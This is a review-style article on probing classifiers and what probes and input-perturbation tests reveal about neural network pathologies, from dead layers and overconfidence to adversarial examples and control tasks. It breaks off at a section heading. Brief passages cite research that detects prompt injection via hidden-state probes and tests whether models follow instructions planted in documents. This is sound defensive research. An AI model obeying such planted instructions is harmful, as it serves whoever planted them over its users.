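# Probe studies of neural network pathologies and what they reveal about internal mechanisms

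## What a probe measures and what counts as a pathology

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of an already trained neural network to test whether those activations predict some property of the input. The idea came from neuroscience, where experimenters in the early 2000s trained classifiers on brain scans to tell what a person was looking at. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016 (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*). Researchers have since used probes to catalogue what networks encode and to diagnose networks that perform badly or perform well for the wrong reasons.

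"Pathology" has no fixed definition in this field. Labatie (2018), in *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to networks at initialization. Studies of trained networks need a wider sense that covers any stable way in which a network fails, or works differently from what we would expect from its score. A single misread digit is therefore not a pathology, but a network that classifies digits with half of its layers idle has one, even if its score is good. So does a language model that regularly gives wrong answers while a probe can predict the right ones from its activations.

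### Layers, activations and the linear probe

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input and becomes the next layer's input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones.

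Probing leaves the network's weights frozen. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about the input's language. The probe takes the layer's activations and classifies the input as English or French, at random to begin with, and then improves as training corrects its errors. If the error settles at a low value, the activations carry the information.

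The standard linear probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of offsets. Wh + b yields one score per answer. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. For a layer of 128 numbers and ten possible digits, such a probe has 1,290 adjustable values, against some two million in a network of 128 such layers. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. This problem is convex: a solution that small steps cannot improve is also the best solution overall. When researchers train the probes to convergence, a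 gap between two layers therefore reflects the layers (and the amount of data), not a lucky start.

A yes-or-no property needs only a single score. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that test whether a language model's activations differ when its input contains planted instructions. Each probe computes z = w·h + b, and the function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts z into a probability.

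The simplest way to score a probe is by its accuracy, or its error rate, on examples kept out of its training. Accuracy misleads when one answer is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers copied activations from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning into runs in which it answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would rescue the correct answer. Only 17% of the copies did so in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate on the LLaMA model. The researchers therefore reported the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the proportion of positives. They also put all activations from the same question in either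 the training data or the test data, because activations from a single chain of reasoning resemble one another and a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising the chain.

Researchers prefer a linear probe to a more powerful one because a sufficiently powerful probe could decode from the raw input whatever it decodes from a deep layer. In a plain stack of layers, each layer computes its activation from the previous one alone, so it cannot contain any information about the correct answer that the input lacked. Alain and Bengio express this using the conditional entropy H(Y|A), the uncertainty about the answer Y that remains once the activation A is known. This uncertainty can stay the same or grow with depth, but it cannot shrink. Neuroscientists know the problem with powerful probes as "decoding from the retina". The light pattern on a retina determines which object a person sees, even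 though the retina does not recognise objects.

The form of the information does change with depth. The last step of a typical image classifier is itself a linear classifier, and the earlier layers rearrange the data until that step can succeed. Alain and Bengio therefore measured how suitable each layer's activations already were for a linear classifier. But most steps between layers are nonlinear, so a later layer may be able to use a property that a linear probe misses, as Ivanova and colleagues point out. For any probe, linear or not, researchers must choose the property and label examples of it beforehand, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, so a probe cannot detect a property that nobody thought to label.

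### The strict and the loose sense of "probe"

Many papers also use "probe" for any input designed to expose a failure, without using a classifier or examining activations. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes such "behavioural probes" as carefully constructed sentences that reveal a model's abilities and biases through their effect on its output. In *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), researchers inserted a one-sentence question with a known answer into documents that a language model had to process, for example by translating them. If the output contained the answer, the model had followed the inserted text as an instruction. If the output contained a translation of the question, the model had treated it as part of the document, and if the translation omitted the question, the model had ignored it.

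*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field into diagnostic probing, which trains a classifier on activations; behavioural probing; and causal probing, which alters activations and observes the output. Only diagnostic probing uses a probe in the strict sense. A behavioural test measures something the network certainly does, because the network itself performs the task, but it treats the network as a black box. A diagnostic classifier uses the network's internal activations, but it is a second trained model, and its own learning may account for part of its success. Researchers check for this with control tasks, which have randomly assigned labels.

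### A network with a dead half

Alain and Bengio's best-known diagnosis concerns a network they built to go wrong. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, and its task was to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small images. They called it "pathologically deep" because much smaller networks do better on the task and ordinary gradient descent could not train a network of this depth. In their trials, training began to break down at around 64 layers.

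Alain and Bengio then added a skip connection, which carried the input pixels directly to layer 64 and combined them there with the output of layer 63. This made the network trainable, and its loss fell. They expected the upper half to become useful at the start, and placed a probe at every layer to see whether the lower half would follow. The lower half never became useful, even after long training. Its weights were not zero, but the probes detected no useful signal passing through it, a failure that the loss had not revealed.

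Depth alone did not keep those layers from training. In the first version of the paper, Alain and Bengio also tried another remedy on a network of the same depth, attaching an extra classifier after every 16 layers and adding its errors to the loss so that the intermediate layers had targets of their own. The whole network trained, although its final error was unimpressive, and the improvement in probe error spread from the early layers to the later ones during training.

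Skip connections do not usually kill layers either. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has many skip connections, each bypassing only a few layers. In a trained ResNet-50, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input, close to guessing among a thousand categories, to 0.31 at the last block. Alain and Bengio found a similarly gradual improvement in Inception v3, another large image classifier, after two weeks of training. That measurement was rougher because some layers produced more than 400,000 numbers per image, and each probe received a random 1,000 of them.

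A probe can have a low error even on a layer that has learned nothing, as Alain and Bengio found when they tested untrained networks. In a small convolutional network for MNIST with random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with most of the drop at the first ReLU. Random layers can also make a property harder to decode. Alain and Bengio generated data that a linear classifier separates perfectly and passed them through 32 untrained fully connected layers. Averaged over 100 such datasets, the probe error rose from almost zero at the input towards 0.5, which is chance level. Because a low error may not be a result of training, several later studies that Belinkov reviews compare their probes with probes on a randomized copy of the network.

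### Decodable, used, and explained

Probe results can lead researchers to make three different claims. A property is decodable if a probe predicts it from the activations better than chance. The network uses the property if removing or changing it alters the output. To explain the property's role in the mechanism, researchers must show which computations produce it and how later computations turn it into the behaviour.

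For some purposes, a probe only needs to decode a signal from the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers on the activations of a deployed language model, which take less compute than running a second language model over every request. Such a classifier is useful if it flags the right requests, even if the model itself does not use the decoded signal.

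The difference between information a probe can decode and information the network uses matters a great deal when explaining how the network works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also pick up a confound, a feature that merely varies with the property under study. A network can give a wrong output while the right answer is decodable, and this requires no unusual mechanism. In a minimal example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the network always ranks the first of two candidate answers higher, so its answer never changes. The exact score of the second varies with the truth, however, and anyone with access to the scores could recover the correct answer every time.

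Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early language model with 12 layers, uses the information a probe finds in it. At every layer, a linear probe removed nearly all uncertainty about whether a noun or verb was singular or plural. This did not show whether BERT used that information to choose "goes" over "go" after "The boy that holds the keys", so the researchers erased what the probe had found and measured the effect on the choice of verb. They concluded that BERT does rely on a linear encoding of number, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs, and that the information passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. This is a step towards a mechanism because it traces the information's route through the network, but it does not yet describe the operations along that route.

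High decodability is also a poor guide to where a property matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Probes on a single direction in its activations were informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but their scores did not single out layer 5, where interventions along that direction had their largest effect.

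Proving that a network uses certain information can still leave the mechanism unknown. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of erasing part-of-speech information from an early layer, where performance may drop even though the network processes parts of speech several layers later. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance after a removal does not prove that the network doesn't use the information, because it may hold the same information in more than one place.

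Linear probes recovered no useful signal about the digit from the dead half of Alain and Bengio's network, which is mainly evidence about decodability. A negative finding can in principle show more than a positive one, because a network cannot use information that its activations do not contain. But a linear probe cannot establish that the information is absent, since it might be present in a nonlinear form. The direct test of use would be to delete the output of layer 63, leave the skip connection in place and see whether the digit error changes. Alain and Bengio report no such test. Their reading, that the network does not use the lower half, is still the most likely one because layer 64 received the raw pixels anyway and did not need the lower half, but they inferred this without measuring it.

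The probes located the idle lower half of the network but did not show how the upper half classified digits or why the lower half stayed idle throughout training. Alain and Bengio offered a general account of failures in very deep networks, which they nicknamed "garbage forwardprop, garbage backprop." In this account, random early layers scramble the input, training computes useless corrections from the scrambled activations, and so the weights stay bad. This would fit the idle lower half, but they did not test it there.

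Idle depth also occurs in modern language models, where researchers now tend to measure it by its effect on performance. Many layers in the second half of these models contribute little to the output, a pattern that *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) calls the "Curse of Depth". In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), a 12-layer model had 12 effective layers, measured by each layer's impact on performance. A 32-layer model with 2.56 times as many parameters performed better but had only 18 effective layers. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) examined Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of effective layers stayed about the same as the models grew. They also found that the models did not use more layers for harder problems.

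Unlike the dead half of the MNIST network, the deeper layers in the sparsity study passed their input on almost unchanged. A probe placed after such a layer should score about as well as one placed before it, so high accuracy there is no evidence that the layer contributes anything to the computation.

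## Tests that change the input and watch the output

In many behavioural tests, the researcher alters an input and records whether the output changes. Networks with high test scores can fail by giving the same answer after the researcher removes almost everything a person would need to answer, and by changing their answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice.

### Deleting words until the answer changes

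Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, began with a common method of explaining a prediction. The method deletes one word from the input and measures how far the network's confidence drops, where confidence means the probability that the network gives to its original answer y. The importance of the word x_i in an input x is

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i)

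where f is that probability. Researchers usually look at the words with the highest values. Feng and colleagues deleted the words with the lowest.

Their procedure, input reduction, computes the importance of every word, deletes the least important one, and repeats this on the shortened input as long as the answer stays the same. Measuring importance directly takes a separate run of the network for each word, so they estimated it from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input number. The estimate picked the same words for deletion. To find the shortest possible inputs, they added a beam search, which considers up to five of the least important words as candidates for deletion at each step instead of only one.

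Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to networks for three tasks. In SQuAD, the network answers a question by picking out a passage from a paragraph. In VQA, the question is about an image. In SNLI, the network receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis. The shortened questions averaged 2.27 words in SQuAD and 2.30 in VQA, and the shortened hypotheses in SNLI averaged 1.50 words. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the network's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

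The search rejects any deletion that changes the answer, so unchanged answers are guaranteed. The result to explain is that the inputs became very short while confidence stayed high. People did much worse on the reduced inputs. On 200 examples per task that the networks had classified correctly, crowd workers' scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA. On SNLI, their score fell from 76.4 to 27.7 when the right answer was entailment but hardly changed when it was "neither", probably because "neither" is a sensible reply to a hypothesis with no content. Workers who compared a reduced input with one cut at random to the same length chose the reduced one about half the time.

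Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the right label on complete, sensible inputs, but doesn't lower its confidence on inputs that should get no answer. Their example is a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, asked of a paragraph that names the practice grounds of two teams. They removed "Broncos" first because it was the least important word. The question then no longer identified a team, but the network's confidence stayed near 0.9 until only "Where did practice Super?" was left.

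If their explanation is right, a network trained to be unsure about reduced inputs should need more words to keep its answer. They fine-tuned the networks to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced inputs. Reduced SQuAD questions then kept 4.97 words on average. The increase was much smaller on VQA, to 2.87 words, and SNLI, to 2.20. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not lengthen the reduced inputs in this way. Overfitting late in training does not seem to cause the pathology, because the SQuAD network behaved similarly earlier in training.

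Overconfidence explains one result less easily. Feng and colleagues ran 150 reduced SNLI inputs, 50 from each class, through a network of a different design, which gave the same answer as the original network 81.3% of the time. A network that always gave one answer would have matched on a third of them. If each network had merely been overconfident in its own way, the two should have agreed less often. Their agreement more likely comes from regularities in the training data, which SNLI is known to have, since other researchers had trained networks to predict its labels from the hypothesis alone. Feng and colleagues mention this but still attribute most of the effect to poor uncertainty estimates.

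### Images with 95% of their pixels masked

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the idea to images, with the dataset as their main subject. They searched for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels S such that f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, where x_S is the image with every other pixel masked, f_c is the network's confidence in class c, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search masks one pixel at a time, choosing the pixel whose removal reduces confidence least. They call it "overinterpretation" when a network assigns high confidence to a class based on regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

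On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they kept the 5% of each image's pixels that survived this search longest. A ResNet18, a common image classifier, was 95.2% accurate on full test images and 94.8% accurate on these reduced images. With 5% of pixels chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The three types of network they tested were on average slightly more confident on the reduced images than on the full ones. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images were 19.2% accurate, compared with roughly 94% for people on intact images.

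Carter and colleagues then asked whether the remnants only exposed a quirk of the trained network. They trained new networks only on 5% remnants and tested them on remnants of the test images. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy. They concluded that the sparse pixels contain real statistical signals that hold across the benchmark.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the pixels were selected by a network that had processed the whole image, and the selection itself can reveal that network's answer. In Carter and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet20, which is smaller than a ResNet18, reached 92.5% accuracy when trained and tested on full images, but 94.9% on remnants selected by a ResNet18, almost exactly the ResNet18's own score. A ResNet18 trained on the ResNet20's remnants fell to the ResNet20's level. Accuracy followed the network that selected the pixels, so at least part of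 the signal probably lies in the selection.

Randomly chosen pixels avoid this problem. A ResNet18 trained on a random 5% of each image reached 51% accuracy, about five times chance. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, an Inception v3 trained on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5%, compared with 77.2% for a standard one on full images. So networks can classify many images in these benchmarks correctly from a small fraction of the pixels. But scattered pixels can still show an object's colours and rough outline, and nobody tested whether people could recognise anything in them.

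ImageNet photographs have too many pixels for the original search, which would take about four billion runs of the network per image. Carter and colleagues therefore used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. On average, 9% of an image was enough for Inception v3 to be at least 90% confident. The selected pixels lay mostly along the borders, although the objects tend to be near the centre. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table, and for traffic lights, they were in the sky. A new Inception v3 trained and tested only on the selected 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, and the claim that border pixels suffice for both training and testing rests on this result. But the concentration of pixels at the border depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version picked pixels near the edges where the original search had not, and one network's selected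 pixels stopped clustering at the bottom edge once the researchers broke ties at random.

A cue can be statistically valid even if it is meaningless. Carter and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which were there because a dermatologist already suspected cancer. Training on such photographs rewards using the ruler as much as using the lesion. A test set from the same clinics contains the same rulers, so the test score does not reveal the problem, whereas ordinary overfitting would lower it. The fault therefore lies partly in the dataset. Researchers call this kind of problem shortcut learning.

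When Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out a fifth of the pixels during training and testing, the ResNet18 needed larger subsets of pixels to make confident predictions. Its accuracy fell by one point on clean images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with noise, blur and other corruptions.

They also rescaled the ResNet18's outputs so that its confidence matched its accuracy on average, and the sufficient subsets grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. General overconfidence therefore explains little of the effect in that network. The network could still be overconfident on these particular inputs, since rescaling corrects only the average.

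### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that a network misclassifies even though the change δ is too small to alter what a person sees. Researchers usually let each pixel change by at most ε, for instance 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to that limit. The attacks work on almost every network, and many of them transfer, meaning that a change computed for one network also fools another.

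An influential early explanation, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in 2015, is that networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way. Suppose a score is simply w·x. Changing x by δ adds w·δ, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε raises the score most by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes much. If networks behave like this, one gradient step should be enough for many attacks, and inputs far from any real image should sometimes get confident answers. Both happen, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that pure noise can trigger a confident classification. Feng and colleagues class their reduced questions as the same kind of "rubbish examples". But near-linearity alone does not explain which directions a trained network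 will be sensitive to, or why separately trained networks should share them.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. They call any function f of the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label y, which is +1 or −1, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Images also contain useful features that are not robust, because they predict the class but a small change can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using these features. On this view, an adversarial example reverses a feature that does predict the class but that people don't notice.

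Ilyas and colleagues tested an odd prediction of the view. They took each training image, say a dog, and picked another class, say cat. They then changed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person, the pictures in the new training set look wrongly labelled. Yet new networks trained on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.3% after normal training. If the changes had been mere glitches of one network, the new networks could have learned nothing useful from them.

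The attack might have added a little visible evidence for the new class, and Gabriel Goh later found a small leak of this sort. A stricter version of the experiment controls for this by always giving the same wrong label to images from the same original class, so relying on what a person can see in a picture would lead the new network to the wrong answer. The network still classified 43.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

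Fragile features in the data would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network fool others, because networks trained on similar data would pick up the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images from one ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

Some adversarial examples work differently. Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not transfer to other networks, and networks trained on them learned nothing that helped with normal images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs. To identify them, the researchers show the original and altered images to four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights. If the four outputs barely change, the attack exploited a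 weakness specific to one network. Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts returned 86% of the non-transferring examples to their correct label, compared with under 5% of ordinary PGD examples. Bugs made up a sizable share of successful attacks when ε was small, while larger changes mostly exploited features of the data. The test assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, so an attack that used a real pattern only one of them had learned would count as a bug.

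Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they contained mainly the features of a robust network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images made networks somewhat robust, which is hard to explain if near-linearity alone causes the problem. But the benefit was small against strong attacks. At ε = 8/255, a network trained normally on the rebuilt images kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples with correct labels. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to fragile features that remain in the rebuilt images.

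A newer explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer of 500 numbers can represent thousands of features if each one is a direction in the space of activations and only a few are active at once. This is called superposition. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others:

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all i ≠ j

where h is the activation, a_j is the strength of feature j and v_j is its direction, with length 1. The sum is interference. It stays small on normal inputs, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

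Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task where they could recompute the true class after any change. The input held separate evidence for each of k classes. A linear network compressed this input to m numbers, then chose the class with the most evidence. PGD attacks matched the theory's formula for the best attack with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When m equalled k, so that every class could have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When the inputs were independent, networks arranged their features differently and 5% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 98% when strong correlations forced the same arrangement on all of them.

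The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image network, and tested whether the directions of the classes in that layer predicted an attack's side effects, such as a rise in the "ship" score when the attack turns a truck into a car. When the layer had two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

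In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, more superposition generally made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so there they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They assessed superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, second networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions of the ResNet18 with less error, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

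Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelled images. If an attack works by activating mixtures of features that the network uses, those mixtures carry information about the class, and a new network can learn from them. The 63.3% result therefore fits both accounts, and both may well be true, with the data supplying the features and the network's limited width making some of them easy to disturb.

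Input tests can prove that a failure exists and that a given input is enough to cause it. For example, the single word "did" was enough to produce the SQuAD network's answer. But these tests cannot establish why the failure happens, because networks that compute in different ways can give the same outputs on every input tried. The experiments that best distinguished between explanations changed the training labels or the width of a layer as well as the input. Stevinson and colleagues could explain failures most fully on their artificial task because they had built it and knew which features the network had to represent.

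## What probe accuracy shows when the truth is known

Researchers can also check probes on tasks where they know the truth in advance. They train a probe on labels that have nothing to do with language, or probe a network for a property that was no use to it in training. Probes score well in both cases, and information theory explains why.

### How much information activations can contain

Activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input does, as Alain and Bengio noted of a plain stack of layers. The general rule is the data processing inequality. For a property T, an input sentence S and activations R,

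I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

where I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate this quantity. A probe's average cross-entropy cannot be lower than the true uncertainty H(T|R), and it exceeds H(T|R) by the error in the probe's probabilities. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit for the mutual information, and a better probe gives a closer one. On this reasoning, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, which contradicts the usual preference for linear probes.

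Pimentel and colleagues then showed that we can learn little about the network from such an estimate. They assume that BERT never produces the same activation for two words in different contexts. This is almost certain if we ignore rounding, because each activation is a long list of numbers that can take any value. One could then in principle work back from the activations to the exact sentence, so they contain just as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself. With unlimited data, a strong enough probe would do equally well on the activations and on the sentence.

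If no information is lost between two layers, a gap in their probe accuracy reflects how easily a given probe can extract the property from each. Belinkov considers measuring this ease of extraction more promising than asking whether the property is present.

Xu and colleagues proposed one such measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). An intercepted message in code has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to someone who cannot break the code. Usable information therefore depends on a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

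I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

Here H_V(T|R) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in V can reach with the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase usable information, as decrypting a text does in an example from *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026). This is why probe error fell from block to block in ResNet-50. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it, if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form.

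*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines a version of mutual information for a predictor that has learned from limited data, which also violates the data processing inequality. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data, as well as on the property and the layer being probed.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, and trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a standard collection of English sentences. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because context doesn't help predict these tags, a probe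 can only succeed by recognising the word from its activation and remembering its tag. It can only guess on words missing from its training data.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorise a tag for nearly every word. It could therefore have reached much of its 97.3% by looking up words, most of which have one usual part of speech, though its low selectivity does not prove that it did.

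On a harder task, the probe had to find which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigned each vocabulary word a fixed rule that linked each occurrence of that word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer reached 93.0% accuracy on these arbitrary links, slightly higher than its 92.3% on the real ones.

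Hewitt and Liang found ways to make the larger probes more selective. With only 10 hidden units, the part-of-speech probe was still 97.2% accurate, while its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%. Training it on fewer sentences also made it more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but made little difference. The simplest probes were generally the most selective, but on grammatical links the larger ones remained more accurate even after tuning. A simple probe may therefore be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure.

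The two part-of-speech probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, the activations did not represent plural proper nouns as a single category.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones, the probe still reached 96.3%, so by accuracy alone the second layer seems to have gained almost nothing from training. But selectivity was about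 11 points higher on the second layer than on the untrained layers, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words there. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation it is given.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the question of whether the activations encode the task or the probe has learned it, because in terms of information there is no difference. Their alternative to random labels is a control function c, which reduces each activation to the identity of the word. They then estimate how much is lost:

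gain = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than word identity for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing for parts of speech is not very informative. BERT did better than word identity on grammatical relations in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. Belinkov reports that later work found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

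Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort a probe needs as part of its score. Suppose that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label y_i the probability p(y_i|x_i) for activation x_i, the message needs

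−Σ log₂ p(y_i|x_i)

bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the full description length must also include the cost of conveying it. Voita and Titov calculate this in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights, with a lower price for weights that need little precision. The online code sends the labels in portions. Alice sends the first 0.1% without any model, and both sides train the same probe on them. She uses this probe to encode the next portion, after which both retrain on everything sent so far. The total is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

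Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. The table gives the length of the variational code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 consists of ELMo's word vectors before the model adds context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
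| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long as the code for the real ones. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code length still shows that the real tags follow a simpler rule. The online code led to the same conclusions, and the results were stable across ten probe settings. Small probes and small training sets had improved selectivity because each limits one of the two kinds of effort that the codes measure. Description-length probes are still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

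Control tasks rest on the assumption that activations contain nothing about random labels, so any success must come from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by resetting all the weights of GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, to random values. If the assumption were right, accuracy on random labels should have stayed the same, but it fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a larger one.

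The drop was steepest for their own method, which trains a prefix of artificial input vectors to make GPT-2 itself output the tag, without a separate classifier. Its accuracy on random tags fell from 74.5% to 7.7% after the reset. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.8 points. But on real parts of speech it scored 94.3% with the trained model and 13.1% with the reset one, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag. The linear probe still reached 38.8% on the reset model, so by this comparison the prefix learned the least by itself.

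This is probably because the random tag depends on the word, and words are easier to identify from a trained GPT-2's activations. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite with ELMo, where probes predicted random tags more accurately from untrained layers than from trained ones. But they had kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset the whole network. Accuracy on a control task therefore measures how well a given probe can identify words from a given set of activations. High control accuracy is a good reason to distrust a probe's score, but subtracting it from that score doesn't give a clean measure of what the network has learned.

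### Properties that the network does not need

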